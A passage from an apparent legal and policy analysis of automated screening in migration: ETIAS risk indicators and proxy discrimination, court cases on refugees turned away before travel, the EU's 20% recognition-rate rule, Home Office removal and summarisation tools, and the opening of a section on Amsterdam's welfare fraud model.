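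| Health, pregnancy, gender identity, marital status | No | None by name |

The word "solely" applies only to sex and age. An indicator for all men is unlawful, and so is one for everyone under 25. An indicator for men under 25 is presumably unlawful too, although a strictly literal reading could permit it because it is based on sex and age, while the wording is "sex or age". An indicator for men of one nationality is allowed if it is proportionate.

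A designer could get around the word "solely" by adding a second trait that excludes almost nobody. For example, "men with primary, secondary or higher education" combines two listed traits but flags nearly the same people as "men". A search of the code for single-trait indicators would miss this indicator, so an auditor would have to remove each trait in turn and check whether the set of flagged people changes.

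The bans do not expressly stop the Central Unit from basing an indicator on nationality alone, but the word "combination" probably rules this out, since one trait is not a combination. The Dutch visa model is stricter on this point because its profiles need at least three traits.

The second ban is absolute and covers information that *reveals* a trait as well as the trait itself. It is hard to decide how much a piece of information must disclose before it "reveals" a trait. The broadest reading would make the list of inputs useless. You can usually guess a Japanese national's first language correctly, so nationality would reveal language and the Central Unit could hardly ever use it. You can also infer a good deal about a person's social origin from their schooling and job. If the ban instead covered only fields that state a trait outright, it would have almost no effect, because the list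 of inputs has no such fields.

The Central Unit will also write indicators for people who need visas. The law governing the EU's Visa Information System, as amended in 2021, uses the same chain of decisions and nearly the same bans. Its list of inputs leaves out education and adds the purpose of the trip, the countries of destination and the country of first entry. Neither EU list includes marital status, which the Dutch foreign ministry uses in its own profiles.

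### Testing an invented indicator

Suppose the Commission has specified overstaying by construction workers as a risk. The Central Unit proposes to flag male construction workers aged 20 to 29 who are nationals of country M and live in its city K. Of the 50,000 people who apply from M each year, 5,000 belong to an ethnic minority. That minority makes up 2,100 of the 3,000 applicants from K.

The indicator meets the requirements that are easy to check. It combines traits that are all on the list, and it isn't based solely on sex or age. No field contains a person's ethnicity. The table shows whom the indicator would flag, with and without the city as a trait, and how many of those people would overstay.

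| | With city K | Without the city |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 200 | 2,000 |
| Members of the minority flagged | 140 (2.8% of them) | 200 (4%) |
| Other applicants flagged | 60 (0.13% of them) | 1,800 (4%) |
| Overstayers among those flagged | 8 (4%) | 60 (3%) |
| People flagged who would leave on time | 192 | 1,940 |

When the indicator includes the city, a member of the minority is 21 times as likely as anyone else to get a hit, and 70% of the applicants who match belong to the minority. If "revealing" includes proxies, the indicator would be hard to defend. The Court of Justice held that a similar ban in air passenger screening covers indirect discrimination. If it took the same view of ETIAS, the indicator would be unlawful.

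Removing the city eliminates the disparity and lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but it increases the number of harmless people sent for review tenfold. Even the minority gets more hits, 200 instead of 140. Frontex could defend the first version by pointing out that it flags fewer people in every group. That is a good argument about total harm, but equality law is concerned with how one group fares compared with another, and K's builders are only slightly more likely to overstay than M's builders in general.

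The second version satisfies both bans but must also be "targeted and proportionate". It would be wrong about 97% of the people it flags. Most of them would wait up to four days and might be asked for documents, a lighter burden than the interviews and two-week delays in the British and Dutch systems. A few who would otherwise have been authorised automatically will be refused. Article 33 does not specify how many such errors are proportionate to flagging 60 overstayers.

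### The Guidance Board and Detroit

The Regulation created an advisory body, the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, to consider problems like that of city K. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, the board has five members. Two come from Frontex's own fundamental rights office and consultative forum. The other three represent the European Data Protection Supervisor, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The chair comes from Germany's data protection authority.

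The Guidance Board advises the Screening Board, which "may" ask for its opinion on the indicators. The Screening Board in turn advises the Central Unit, whose officials write the rules. The Guidance Board's advice therefore reaches those officials only through another advisory body, and it binds neither the Screening Board nor the Central Unit.

The Board's first guidance note, listed in Frontex's register as *Guidance note 1*, concerns the risk of discrimination in the screening rules. *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that the Board gave nationality, country of residence and city of residence as examples of prohibited indicators, because they may act as proxies for colour, race or ethnic origin. The Board illustrated this with an applicant from Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American.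 Such an applicant could face more racial bias even if nobody knows their race.

Detroit is a good example because an applicant's city can indicate race better than nationality does. An official who knows only that an applicant is American knows little about the applicant's race. If the official also knows that the applicant lives in Detroit, a guess that the applicant is Black will be right about four times in five, assuming that the residents who travel resemble the city's population. When applicants come from an ethnically uniform country, an official can infer more about their ethnicity from their nationality than from their street address.

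One objection is that the Regulation lists nationality and residence as permitted inputs, and an advisory board cannot delete them. If the board means that nobody may ever use them, it contradicts the law it advises on. Frontex could also cite *Jyske Finans*, in which the Court of Justice refused to equate one country of birth with one ethnic origin.

Frontex could reply that the listed inputs can never count as "information revealing" race. But race itself isn't on the list, so under that reading the absolute ban would have no effect unless the Central Unit is allowed to use unlisted data. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless.

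Deciding case by case is probably the best way to give both paragraphs some effect. Nationality and residence are then lawful inputs in general, but unlawful in any indicator where they stand in for race. This fits the Board's reported reasoning that these traits "may" be proxies. On this reading, an indicator covering American students from every city would be acceptable as far as race is concerned, but one covering only students in Detroit would need to be dropped or redrawn.

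A case-by-case rule depends on someone testing each case, and Article 33 requires the Central Unit to assess every indicator before use and evaluate it afterwards. If an indicator uses a city, the Central Unit can assess it before use without asking applicants about race, because census figures exist for places like Detroit. These figures would give only a rough answer, since the residents who can afford a trip to Europe may not be representative of the city. Evaluating the indicator after use is harder, because the Central Unit would know which applications matched and what the national units decided, but not the applicants' ethnicity. Comparing refusal rates between cities with different populations would be better than nothing, but it could mislead because applicants may not be representative of their cities.

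The Guidance Board has been working on these tests since at least 2023, when it heard about an FRA project on the risk of discrimination in the screening algorithm, according to eucrim's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*. FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets* reports that in June 2025 the Board discussed the method behind the screening rules and the criteria for assessing indicators in advance. In April 2026, according to FRA, it discussed evaluations before and after use. These notices give the topics but not the criteria, so an outsider still cannot tell whether the Detroit indicator would pass.

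The Board's second note, from November 2025, concerns the rights of people who are refused. *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025) explains that the note covers clear reasons, access to the file, and transparency where a decision relies on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling. This partly answers a criticism in Völkerrechtsblog's *The processing of health related data* that applicants' data rights under the Regulation are designed around the national unit's decision and take no account of the screening rules. A builder from city K could use the rights in the note to correct a wrong job title in his file, but it is unclear whether they would let him object that the Central Unit should never have chosen city K. If the national unit authorised his trip after the extra check, he would have no refusal to appeal.

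### How much discretion Frontex has

The Ligue des droits humains, which had brought the case on passenger data, asked Belgium's constitutional court to annul the 2024 law that set up the country's ETIAS unit. It argued that the ETIAS Regulation does not define the risks precisely enough and leaves the Commission to specify them. It also objected that the screening rules involve artificial intelligence, which might prevent applicants from finding out the criteria.

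The same complaint applies at least as strongly to Frontex, because it can combine the traits in paragraph 4 in so many ways. With 60 nationalities, six age ranges, two sexes, four levels of education and ten job groups, it could build 28,800 combinations without including cities. The ban on relying solely on sex or age rules out hardly any of these, and none includes a race or religion.

The Cour constitutionnelle held that it had no jurisdiction to review Article 33, which is part of an EU regulation. But it addressed the argument about discretion when it considered the Belgian law's use of the Regulation's definition of "security risk". The court reasoned that this broad definition does not give the authorities unlimited discretion, because the Commission must define the risk more precisely and then specify the particular risks, and the indicators must meet the conditions in Article 33.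 It added that the European Court of Human Rights accepts less clarity in laws on national security than in other laws.

This is correct, but the Central Unit could obey every limit the court mentioned and still choose between thousands of combinations. Of the conditions in Article 33, "targeted and proportionate" restricts that choice most, and the Central Unit itself first decides whether it has complied. The Dutch foreign ministry's model has faults, but the ministry has committed itself to numerical cut-offs for its profiles. Frontex could adopt a similar rule, for example that at least 1,000 people in past records must match an indicator and that they must have overstayed at least three times as often as other applicants. An auditor could check whether Frontex followed such a rule.

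### The question in case C-846/25

The Belgian court rejected most of the Ligue's complaints but was unsure about one, so it sent that one to the Court of Justice, the only court that can declare an EU regulation invalid. The request, case C-846/25, arrived on 17 December 2025.

The Regulation's definition of a security risk covers the risk of any threat to a member state's "public policy, internal security or international relations". In *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (EUR-Lex, 2026), the Belgian court asks whether this definition breaches the rights to privacy and data protection because it does not specify the purpose of using people's data precisely enough. EU data protection law requires authorities to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes, a rule known as purpose limitation. The answer will matter in every member state that uses ETIAS because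 the definition is the EU's own, although Statewatch describes the case as a challenge to Belgium's definition and its implementing law.

The Ligue objects that the definition extends well beyond terrorism and serious crime. The Regulation could have been drafted more narrowly, as it is for the watchlist that ETIAS will also have. The authorities may add people to that list only if they suspect them of a terrorist or other serious offence, or have factual grounds to believe they will commit one. No such restriction applies to security risk as a basis for indicators.

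The vagueness causes a practical problem for designers as well as a legal one. They need a recorded event for the indicators to predict, and no database records threats to a country's international relations. If officials had refused people for that reason, those refusals would be the closest available record. The indicators would then predict which applicants officials regard as such threats, and nobody could check whether the officials had been right.

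The Court of Justice could strike the definition down, in which case the EU would have to write a narrower one before anybody could safely base an indicator on security risk. It could also keep the definition and read limits into it, as it did with the law on passenger data. Or it could agree with the Belgian court that the Commission's later acts make the definition precise enough. The argument against this last option is that the law authorising the data collection should make the purpose clear, rather than leaving that to acts the Commission may change every six months.

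None of these outcomes would settle the argument over Detroit. The referred question does not cover the definition of illegal immigration risk, which raises separate problems for people who may seek asylum, or whether nationality or residence may serve as an input. To get an answer about those inputs, a refused applicant would have to persuade a national court to refer a new question.

### Delays and the use of AI

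ETIAS was due to start in late 2026. On 12 August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed it indefinitely. *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributed the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, which had finished its roll-out only in April. The management board of eu-LISA, the agency that builds and runs the EU's border databases, was to discuss a new plan in September. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported that in mid-October there was still no launch date and the application portal was closed. By then, Frontex and ECTAA, a group representing travel agents, had found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers.

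The delay may help with unfinished legal work. According to Statewatch, Frontex warned in a March 2026 report, covering preparations between April and September 2025, that the risk of having no data protection impact assessment for ETIAS had increased since earlier reports. Privacy notices and data protection guidelines were also unfinished. Frontex blamed continuing "legal uncertainty" on the Commission, which had not issued guidance due in 2024. The Commission did not reply when Statewatch asked about this.

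An impact assessment is supposed to shape a system before anyone builds it. If Frontex writes it after the software is finished and the indicators are chosen, any serious finding will be expensive to act on. The Home Office faced a similar complaint over its streaming tool, which claimants said had no impact assessment at all.

It is also unclear how much of ETIAS will remain a plain set of rules. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA has said the system may use AI, and that in one of its reports the agency envisages AI tools handling the whole process of marking a person as a risk. Statewatch also quotes the academic Niovi Vavoula, who warns that "all options are open".

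The legal problem depends on what the AI is used for. A model could search the entry and exit records for traits that correlate with overstaying, which is close to what Article 33 already expects the Commission to do with statistics. It could also suggest indicators for Central Unit staff to approve. Statewatch thinks the court's judgment on passenger data rules this out, though lawyers disagree about how far that judgment restricts machine learning. A model that took over the national unit's assessment would be much harder to defend, because Article 26 requires that unit to assess applicants individually and forbids automatic decisions based on an indicator.

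The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to assess the security, migration or health risk of someone who wants to enter the EU. Developers of such systems must examine their data for bias, and under strict conditions they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so. That could give Frontex the information it will otherwise lack when it tests an indicator for racial effects. But the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The screening may therefore fall outside the Act if officials write the indicators by hand and the software only looks for matches, even though it could flag the same people as a trained model.

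Large EU databases also get extra time to comply with the Act. As the Act stood in spring 2026, AI components of systems such as ETIAS did not have to comply until the end of 2030 if they were in operation before 2 August 2027. If ETIAS had opened on schedule, it could therefore have run for about four years without meeting the Act's requirements. Its launch has been postponed indefinitely, so it may miss the August 2027 cut-off, and any AI in it would then lose the extension.

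## Non-refoulement in visa, asylum and removal screening

The ETIAS Regulation counts illegal immigration as a risk, and some of the people its indicators flag will be refugees. A woman who flies in as a tourist and claims asylum a week later has given a false purpose for her trip, which travel screening is meant to catch. Refugee law still protects her if her fear of persecution is well founded.

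How designers handle the conflict between screening and non-refoulement depends largely on where a person is when a state screens her. Before she travels, the screening often aims to detect whether she might claim asylum. At an EU border, how fast officials process her claim depends partly on whether the success rate of other applicants from her country is above or below a threshold. Once she faces removal, an undecided claim is supposed to halt it.

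### Prague Airport

In July 2001 British immigration officers began checking passengers at Prague Airport before they boarded flights to the UK. Without software or scores, the officers tried to predict who would claim asylum after arrival, an event that British visa profiles still use. Czech citizens did not need visas at the time, only leave to enter. Officers refused leave to anyone who said they would claim asylum and to anyone they thought was hiding such a plan, and no airline would then carry that person.

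The operation reduced asylum claims, as intended. In the three weeks before it began, Czech nationals, nearly all of them Roma, made more than 200 asylum claims at British entry points. In the next three weeks they made 20, and officers in Prague refused 110 travellers.

Six of those travellers and a Roma rights organisation went to court, supported by the UN refugee agency. In *Regina v. Immigration Officer at Prague Airport and another* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found no breach of the Refugee Convention. Under the Convention, a refugee must be outside their own country, and the six had never left theirs. Lord Bingham also held that Article 33 protects people who have already reached the state's territory. He quoted a 1953 commentary that called it a refugee's "hard luck" if he failed to get past the frontier guards.

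The claimants argued that a state which promises not to return refugees acts in bad faith if it stops them from setting out. Bingham replied that good faith requires a state to do what it agreed to do, not significantly more. This is a defensible way to read a treaty, since governments have repeatedly refused to accept a duty to admit people. It also means the ban on return did not restrict the Prague operation at all.

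Nobody examined the reasons for fleeing of the 110 people turned away in Prague. By a rough estimate, up to eight of them would have been allowed to stay in the UK, assuming that all of them meant to claim asylum. In 2000 the Home Office decided 1,800 Czech claims and allowed 20 people to stay, ten of them as refugees. About 6% of Czech appeals were succeeding in early 2001. If everyone refused had appealed and done equally well, about 7% of claimants would have been allowed to stay.

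The discrimination claim succeeded. An observer from the Roma organisation watched most UK flights on 51 days in early 2002 and recorded these results:

| | Roma | Other passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 78 | 6,170 |
| Refused | 68 (87%) | 14 (0.2%) |
| Taken for a second interview | 80% | under 1% |

The trial judge had accepted that officers refused more Roma because more Roma were likely to seek asylum. Two of the three appeal judges added that officers were suspicious of Roma as potential asylum seekers, not as Roma. Baroness Hale, who gave the leading opinion on this point in the House of Lords, answered that officers used ethnicity alone to decide whom to suspect, and that acting on an ethnic stereotype is direct discrimination even if the stereotype is accurate.

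Hale also corrected a statistical mistake by noting that even if almost all Czech asylum seekers are Roma, it does not follow that almost all Roma are asylum seekers. She gave equal weight to the low refusal rate for non-Roma passengers, because officers who questioned everyone equally would probably have had doubts about more than 14 of them. In one test, two young women with similar incomes and travel plans tried to board. Officers let the non-Roma woman through after five minutes and refused the Roma woman after a longer interview.

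A minister had authorised officers to discriminate against Roma a few months before the operation began. The government did not rely on this and insisted that its officers had treated everybody alike, so the court did not decide whether the authorisation could have made the operation lawful. Because officers had kept no record of passengers' ethnicity, the Home Office could not contradict the observer's count.

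In a designer's terms, British law let the Home Office use "will claim asylum" as a target and prohibited only the way officers predicted it. Three of the six claimants had openly said they would seek asylum, and Hale noted that they could not complain of discrimination, because officers had refused them for those plans.

### Visa applicants in a third country

The Czech claimants' refugee claim was unusually weak because they had not left their home country. People who flee to a neighbouring country and apply for a visa there already meet the part of the refugee definition that requires being outside one's home country.

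In *X and X v. Belgium* (2017), a couple from Aleppo and their three children applied at the Belgian embassy in Beirut for short-stay visas valid only in Belgium, which the EU's Visa Code allows on humanitarian grounds. One parent said that an armed group had abducted and tortured him, and the family said they would claim asylum on arrival. Belgium refused the visas because the family meant to stay for more than 90 days. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Visa Code covers only short stays. A visa application made in order to seek asylum therefore fell outside EU law, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights did not apply.

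Advocate General Mengozzi, the court's adviser in the case, had recommended the opposite. He argued that Belgium was applying EU law when it decided on the family's visa application, and that it would have to grant the visa if there were substantial grounds for believing that a refusal would expose them to torture or inhuman treatment. His reading avoids the judgment's odd result that the family fell outside the Visa Code because they were honest about their plans.

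Another Syrian family took a similar refusal to the European Court of Human Rights in *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020). The European Convention on Human Rights protects only people within a state's jurisdiction, and the family argued that they were within Belgium's because it had exercised public power over them by deciding on their visas. The court disagreed because embassy staff had no control over the family, who had chosen to apply there and were free to leave. It held that processing an application was not enough to create jurisdiction, since otherwise anyone in the world could come under the Convention by applying for a visa. The court declared the case inadmissible, so it did not consider what might happen to the family without a visa.

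Some authorities hold that non-refoulement also applies when a state physically stops people outside its territory. In 1993 the US Supreme Court allowed the coast guard to intercept Haitians at sea and return them to Haiti, but the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights later found that this breached Article 33. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy for taking migrants from the open sea to Libya. UNHCR holds that the duty applies wherever a state has effective authority over a person.

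The disagreement is about whether a visa decision is the kind of authority over a person that triggers the ban on return. The decision determines whether the applicant can travel safely and legally. But the official does not detain the applicant or send them anywhere, and if visa decisions counted, each state would owe duties to an unlimited number of people through its embassies. European courts have taken the narrower view that they do not count, so a visa-scoring system can treat likely asylum seekers as a risk without breaching the ban. Equality law may still forbid the system's inputs, as it did in the Prague case.

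### Asylum claims as visa abuse in the UK

In May 2025, CP24's *UK set to restrict visas for nationalities most likely to claim asylum* (2025), an AFP news agency report, quoted a Home Office spokesperson on people who arrive on work and study visas and then claim asylum: "we are building intelligence on the profile of these individuals". The aim was to identify them "earlier and faster". Some press coverage described this as a plan to build predictive models, but the statement does not specify that. A profile could be a machine-learning model or, as in the visit-visa tool, a list of three traits.

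The measure the government announced in March 2026 was much cruder than either. The Home Office said in *Visa brake imposed on 4 countries after widespread visa abuse* that it would stop issuing study visas to nationals of Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan, and skilled worker visas to Afghans. The University of Cambridge's *Visa Brake for students from Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan* says officials will refuse any student visa application from these nationals made abroad from 26 March 2026, whichever country they apply from. A Sudanese student who has lived in Kenya since childhood would be refused, as would one applying from Khartoum. In scoring terms, nationality is the only input, and any of the four nationalities puts a student over the threshold for refusal.

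As evidence for the rule, the Home Office wrote that asylum applications by students from the four countries had risen "to over 470% of their 2021 level". That is an increase of more than 370%, but The PIE News' *UK government halts study visas from Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar, Sudan* (2026) reports the Home Office as saying that they rose by more than 470%. The increase is also hard to judge without the starting number, because a rise from 10 claims to 47 is the same percentage as a rise from 1,000 to 4,700.

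The PIE News also reports migration experts' objection that these nationalities are not the largest source of claims from visa holders. The Home Office could accept that and still defend its choice, because it called them "among the most likely" to claim, which is a statement about rates. If 40 of 100 students from one country claim asylum and 500 of 10,000 from another do, the first country has the higher rate even though the second produces far more claims. However, the Home Office reports that claims by Afghan workers now outnumber the visas issued, so this figure is not a normal rate. This is possible only because people may claim in a later year than they received their visas.

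The larger problem is that "abuse", like the criteria for the visit-visa nationality list, covers well-founded asylum claims as well as unfounded ones. In recent years the Home Office has accepted most Sudanese asylum claims at the first decision, yet each claim counts as evidence for keeping later students out. The government can reasonably reply that study visas are for studying and that it may choose other routes for refugees. Under the Prague judgment and *M.N.*, that reply is probably enough to answer an objection based on the ban on return. Even so, a target that counted only failed claims would distinguish misuse of the visa from a need for protection, and the Home Office already has the data to build one.

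### ETIAS and the humanitarian exception

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), which created ETIAS, writes a similar target into law. It defines illegal immigration risk as the risk that a traveller will not meet the conditions of entry and stay in the Schengen Borders Code. These include a valid passport, enough money, and a credible purpose for a stay of no more than 90 days. Somebody who plans to ask for asylum will almost by definition fail the last condition. ETIAS covers only nationalities that need no visa, but these include Venezuelans and Colombians, who make many asylum claims in Spain.

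The Borders Code applies without prejudice to the rights of refugees, so a guard may not turn away an asylum seeker simply for lacking money or a hotel booking. But this safeguard helps only people who reach the border. Under ETIAS, airlines must check before boarding that each passenger has an authorisation, so a person who is refused one may never reach the border.

The target may also include asylum seekers by accident. A visitor who claims asylum in the second month and stays lawfully while waiting for a decision has no exit record. Unless somebody updates the file, that visitor could appear as an overstayer in the statistics the Commission uses to define the risks.

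According to the Cour constitutionnelle, the Ligue des droits humains objected in the Belgian ETIAS case that the Regulation mixes security with border management and so treats migration as a form of crime. The criticism is broad, but it describes the design fairly, because a possible terrorist and a possible asylum seeker both produce a "hit" that a national unit reviews manually.

European Union rules allow a member state, in exceptional circumstances, to issue an authorisation on humanitarian grounds, for reasons of national interest or because of international obligations. The authorisation is valid only for a limited territory and period. A state can issue it even after a refusal, so it could correct some mistakes. For instance, a Venezuelan journalist who matched an indicator and needed to leave within days could travel to Spain if Spain agreed.

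The exception will probably help few people, because the state "should have the possibility" of using it but has no duty to. The application form asks about identity, education, job and family ties to EU citizens but not about fear of persecution, so a refugee has to know that the exception exists and ask for it. A truthful "yes" to a background question about recent stays in war zones sends the application to manual review. The ground of "international obligations" may also be narrower than it appears. If *M.N.* is right that a state has no obligations to applicants abroad under the European Convention on Human Rights, there may be no obligation for the authorisation to fulfil.

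Another obstacle may be *X and X*, in which the Court of Justice refused to let people use a short-stay visa to begin a long stay as asylum seekers. A government could make the same argument about an ETIAS authorisation, which allows stays of at most 90 days. The ETIAS exception is worded differently enough for that argument to be disputed, but no court has ruled on it.

The Regulation's drafters could have done more, as its rules for family members of EU citizens show. Officials must assess these family members only for security concerns, not for migration risks. It would be harder to exempt refugees in the same way, since no document identifies them in advance, but the EU could forbid indicators from using any data that count successful asylum claims as a harm.

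### The 20% rule at the EU's borders

Since 12 June 2026, the EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation has sorted asylum seekers partly by their nationality's recognition rate. This is the share of first decisions on applicants of that nationality that grant either refugee status or protection from a real risk of serious harm, such as torture. If the latest yearly EU-wide average is 20% or lower, officials must put the applicant through an accelerated procedure. The test compares each nationality's rate with a single threshold and uses no machine learning or individual score.

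Officials normally have six months to decide a claim, or three months in an accelerated case. Applicants who arrive at an external border without meeting the entry conditions go through a border procedure that should finish within 12 weeks, including any appeal. After a refusal in a faster procedure, applicants have between five and ten days to appeal, compared with at least two weeks in an ordinary case. They also lose the automatic right to stay until a court has decided the appeal, but they can ask the court for permission to stay and may remain while it considers the request.

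Officials should not apply the rule if the applicant's country has changed significantly since the statistics came out, or if the applicant belongs to a group that the national average does not represent. They may move a complicated case to the ordinary procedure, and they must move a case there if the faster procedure does not allow them to properly support a person with special needs, such as a torture victim. Unaccompanied children go through the border procedure only on security grounds.

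The exception for unrepresentative averages matters because an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 10,000 people from one country apply and 15% get protection, including 70% of the 500 gay men among them. The rate for everyone else is then about 12%. A gay applicant should be exempt, but Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, does not publish recognition rates by reason for the claim, and many people will not disclose their sexuality to an official they have just met. If he does not disclose it on the first day, the rule applies the 15% average to him.

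At a recognition rate of 15%, the authorities themselves have found that 15 in every 100 applicants are owed protection, and some of the other 85 will win on appeal. The formula for thresholds shows the trade-off the EU has implicitly accepted by setting its threshold at 20%. At that rate, 20 of every 100 applicants qualify and 80 do not, so hurrying all of them is worthwhile only if rushing one person who needs protection is at most four times as bad as giving one other applicant the longer procedure. That ratio is low if rushing leads to a wrongful return, but it may be fair if the only result is a quicker answer.

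Defenders of the rule say the second description is correct, because every applicant still gets a personal interview and an individual decision. A recognition rate can never be the reason for a refusal, and a refugee who gets a correct decision in ten weeks is better off than one who waits a year. The rule would breach the ban on return only if it made wrongful refusals or removals before an appeal more likely.

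There are reasons to think it might. A traumatised person may need months to describe what happened, and a medical report or a document from home takes time to arrive. The 15 need that time most, because they have something to prove. Staff who know that a file is on the fast track also know that most claims from the applicant's country fail. The protection for torture victims depends on officials recognising the victim early, which is harder in a short procedure.

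The rule could also reinforce itself. If 22% of a nationality's applicants need protection and officials wrongly refuse 5% of those people in the ordinary procedure, the recorded rate is 20.9% and the rule does not apply. If one unusual year then pushes the rate below 20%, all applicants of that nationality go through the faster procedure, where officials wrongly refuse 12% of those who need protection. The recorded rate is now 19.4%, so the nationality stays in the faster procedure although its need for protection has not changed. Regulators could detect this by comparing success rates on appeal before and after a nationality crosses the threshold, which is one reason the rule allows officials to consider large differences between first and final decisions.

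An asylum claim can also receive an "individual examination" that involves little individual attention. The British Home Office now uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The tool does not score anyone. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked failed, and that applicants may correct the interview transcript but never see the summary. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. A failed summary does not always lead to a wrong decision, because the official can go back to the transcript, but an official with a short deadline has less reason to do so.

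### Why a low error rate is not enough

An agency might defend a fast procedure by citing its average error rate. The table compares two invented asylum offices that each decide 1,000 claims, 150 of them from applicants who need protection.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| People needing protection but refused | 15 | 25 |
| People not needing protection but accepted | 35 | 5 |
| Total errors | 50 | 30 |
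| Average error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Share of people needing protection who are refused | 10% | 17% |

Office B has the better average but is more dangerous to refugees. The average combines two mistakes that the law treats differently. Accepting somebody who does not qualify costs the state money and may weaken its immigration rules, but it does not breach the ban on return. The average also becomes a worse measure as recognition rates fall. For a nationality with a recognition rate of 2%, an office that refused everybody without opening a file would be wrong in only 2% of cases, a lower error rate than either office in the table.

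Counting only wrongful refusals would be an improvement and would show that Office A is safer. But its 135 correct decisions about other refugees still would not offset the 15 wrong ones.

The European Court of Human Rights judges a removal by what the state knew or should have known at the time, so a removal that leads to ill-treatment does not always breach Article 3. In *Vilvarajah v. the United Kingdom* (1991), Britain had sent five Tamil men back to Sri Lanka, where some of them were ill-treated. The court found no breach because the evidence available before the removals did not show a sufficiently real risk to these men in particular, and British officials had considered their cases carefully.

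Non-refoulement partly requires officials to examine the evidence, and an error rate does not measure whether they did. Suppose an office refuses two refugees. One gave a vague account, which officials investigated thoroughly and reasonably disbelieved. The other submitted a medical report of torture that nobody read. Each refusal counts as one error, but the second refugee has a much stronger case against the office. A scoring system makes unread evidence more likely if it sends files from groups with low recognition rates to staff who have too little time to read them.

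Appeals can correct many of the remaining mistakes if the applicant is still in the country. If a court would overturn ten of Office A's 15 wrongful refusals and everyone can stay for the appeal, five refugees remain at risk. If the state removes six of those ten before they win their appeals, 11 people will have faced the danger that non-refoulement is meant to prevent. Barring the state from removing anyone until a court has considered their request to stay gives each applicant a protection that better average accuracy cannot.

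### The British tool for prioritising removals

The Home Office uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases officials should act on, including cases for removal. The department describes it as a rule-based workflow tool, part of a "Business Rules programme", not machine learning. In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) lists IPIC among the Home Office's AI tools and calls it opaque. The claim that it is opaque is easier to support than the claim that it is AI. In November 2024 the ICO, the UK's information and data protection regulator, ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of the IPIC documents because disclosure would harm immigration control.

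British immigration staff record obstacles to a removal as "barriers", including undecided asylum claims, pending appeals, missing passports and serious illnesses. Grouping them is convenient for planning because each can stop a flight, but they have little in common in law. The department tries to overcome a missing passport, whereas it must not remove someone whose asylum claim is still undecided. The immigration rules that the House of Lords quoted in the Prague case already provided that officials would take no action to require an asylum applicant to leave before deciding the claim.

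A ranking tool could represent that rule as a hard constraint or as a penalty. In a hypothetical penalty system, a person gets 12 points for a serious conviction and loses five for each barrier to removal. A convicted man with an undecided asylum claim scores seven and ranks above a man with six points and no barriers. If the claim were a hard constraint, the convicted man would not appear on the removal list. Under the penalty system, the legal ban would still apply even if the tool ranked him first, but an official would have to notice the claim and stop the case. Outsiders cannot readily check how IPIC treats each barrier because the Home Office has withheld part of the material about it.

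Even a hard constraint protects only people whose records are up to date. An Afghan man whose asylum claim failed in 2019 might have had no barrier on his file in September 2021, a month after the Taliban took Kabul. Officials would hardly have missed the takeover, but they could easily miss that an Iranian woman has converted to Christianity since her refusal, or that police in her home town have arrested her brother. "No barrier recorded" means only that nobody has entered one, so a tool that treats it as "safe to remove" is using missing information as a finding about risk.

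The official who reviews the recommendation is supposed to prevent this. Training material obtained by Privacy International, a campaign group, shows that officials must give a written explanation to reject an IPIC recommendation but only have to click a button to accept one. Recording rejections is sensible because it helps designers find where the rules go wrong, but requiring an explanation only for rejections makes it easier to accept. Visa officers in Croydon had a similar incentive, because they faced extra review when they went against a rating.

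For removals, the department could shift the burden to the official, who would have to enter the date on which anyone last assessed the danger in the country of return, and say what has changed since, before accepting a recommendation to remove someone. The software could block acceptance if the field is empty or the date is older than the latest official information on that country. This check would not test the quality of the assessment, but it would stop officials from treating an old refusal as current.

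On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which reviews the electronic tagging of migrants. Computer Weekly reported that the group accused the Home Office of breaching privacy law, and that the 94-page complaint could lead to a ban on the unlawful use of algorithms to recommend deportations. An earlier complaint by the group about GPS tags on asylum seekers had succeeded. Chiusi still listed IPIC among the Home Office's tools in October 2026.

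## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam gave journalists the code and documents behind a welfare model when they asked in January 2023, whereas the Home Office has withheld parts of its documents on the removal tool. Amsterdam's model selected applications for social assistance for investigation. It was not a border system, but it is relevant here because its designers tried to build the ban on discrimination into a trained model, measured whether they had succeeded and let outsiders check the result.

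Amsterdam began designing the model, *Slimme Check* or Smart Check, in 2019. That year the Dutch learned that their national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, based on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The method and figures are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

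### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for social assistance and passes the suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

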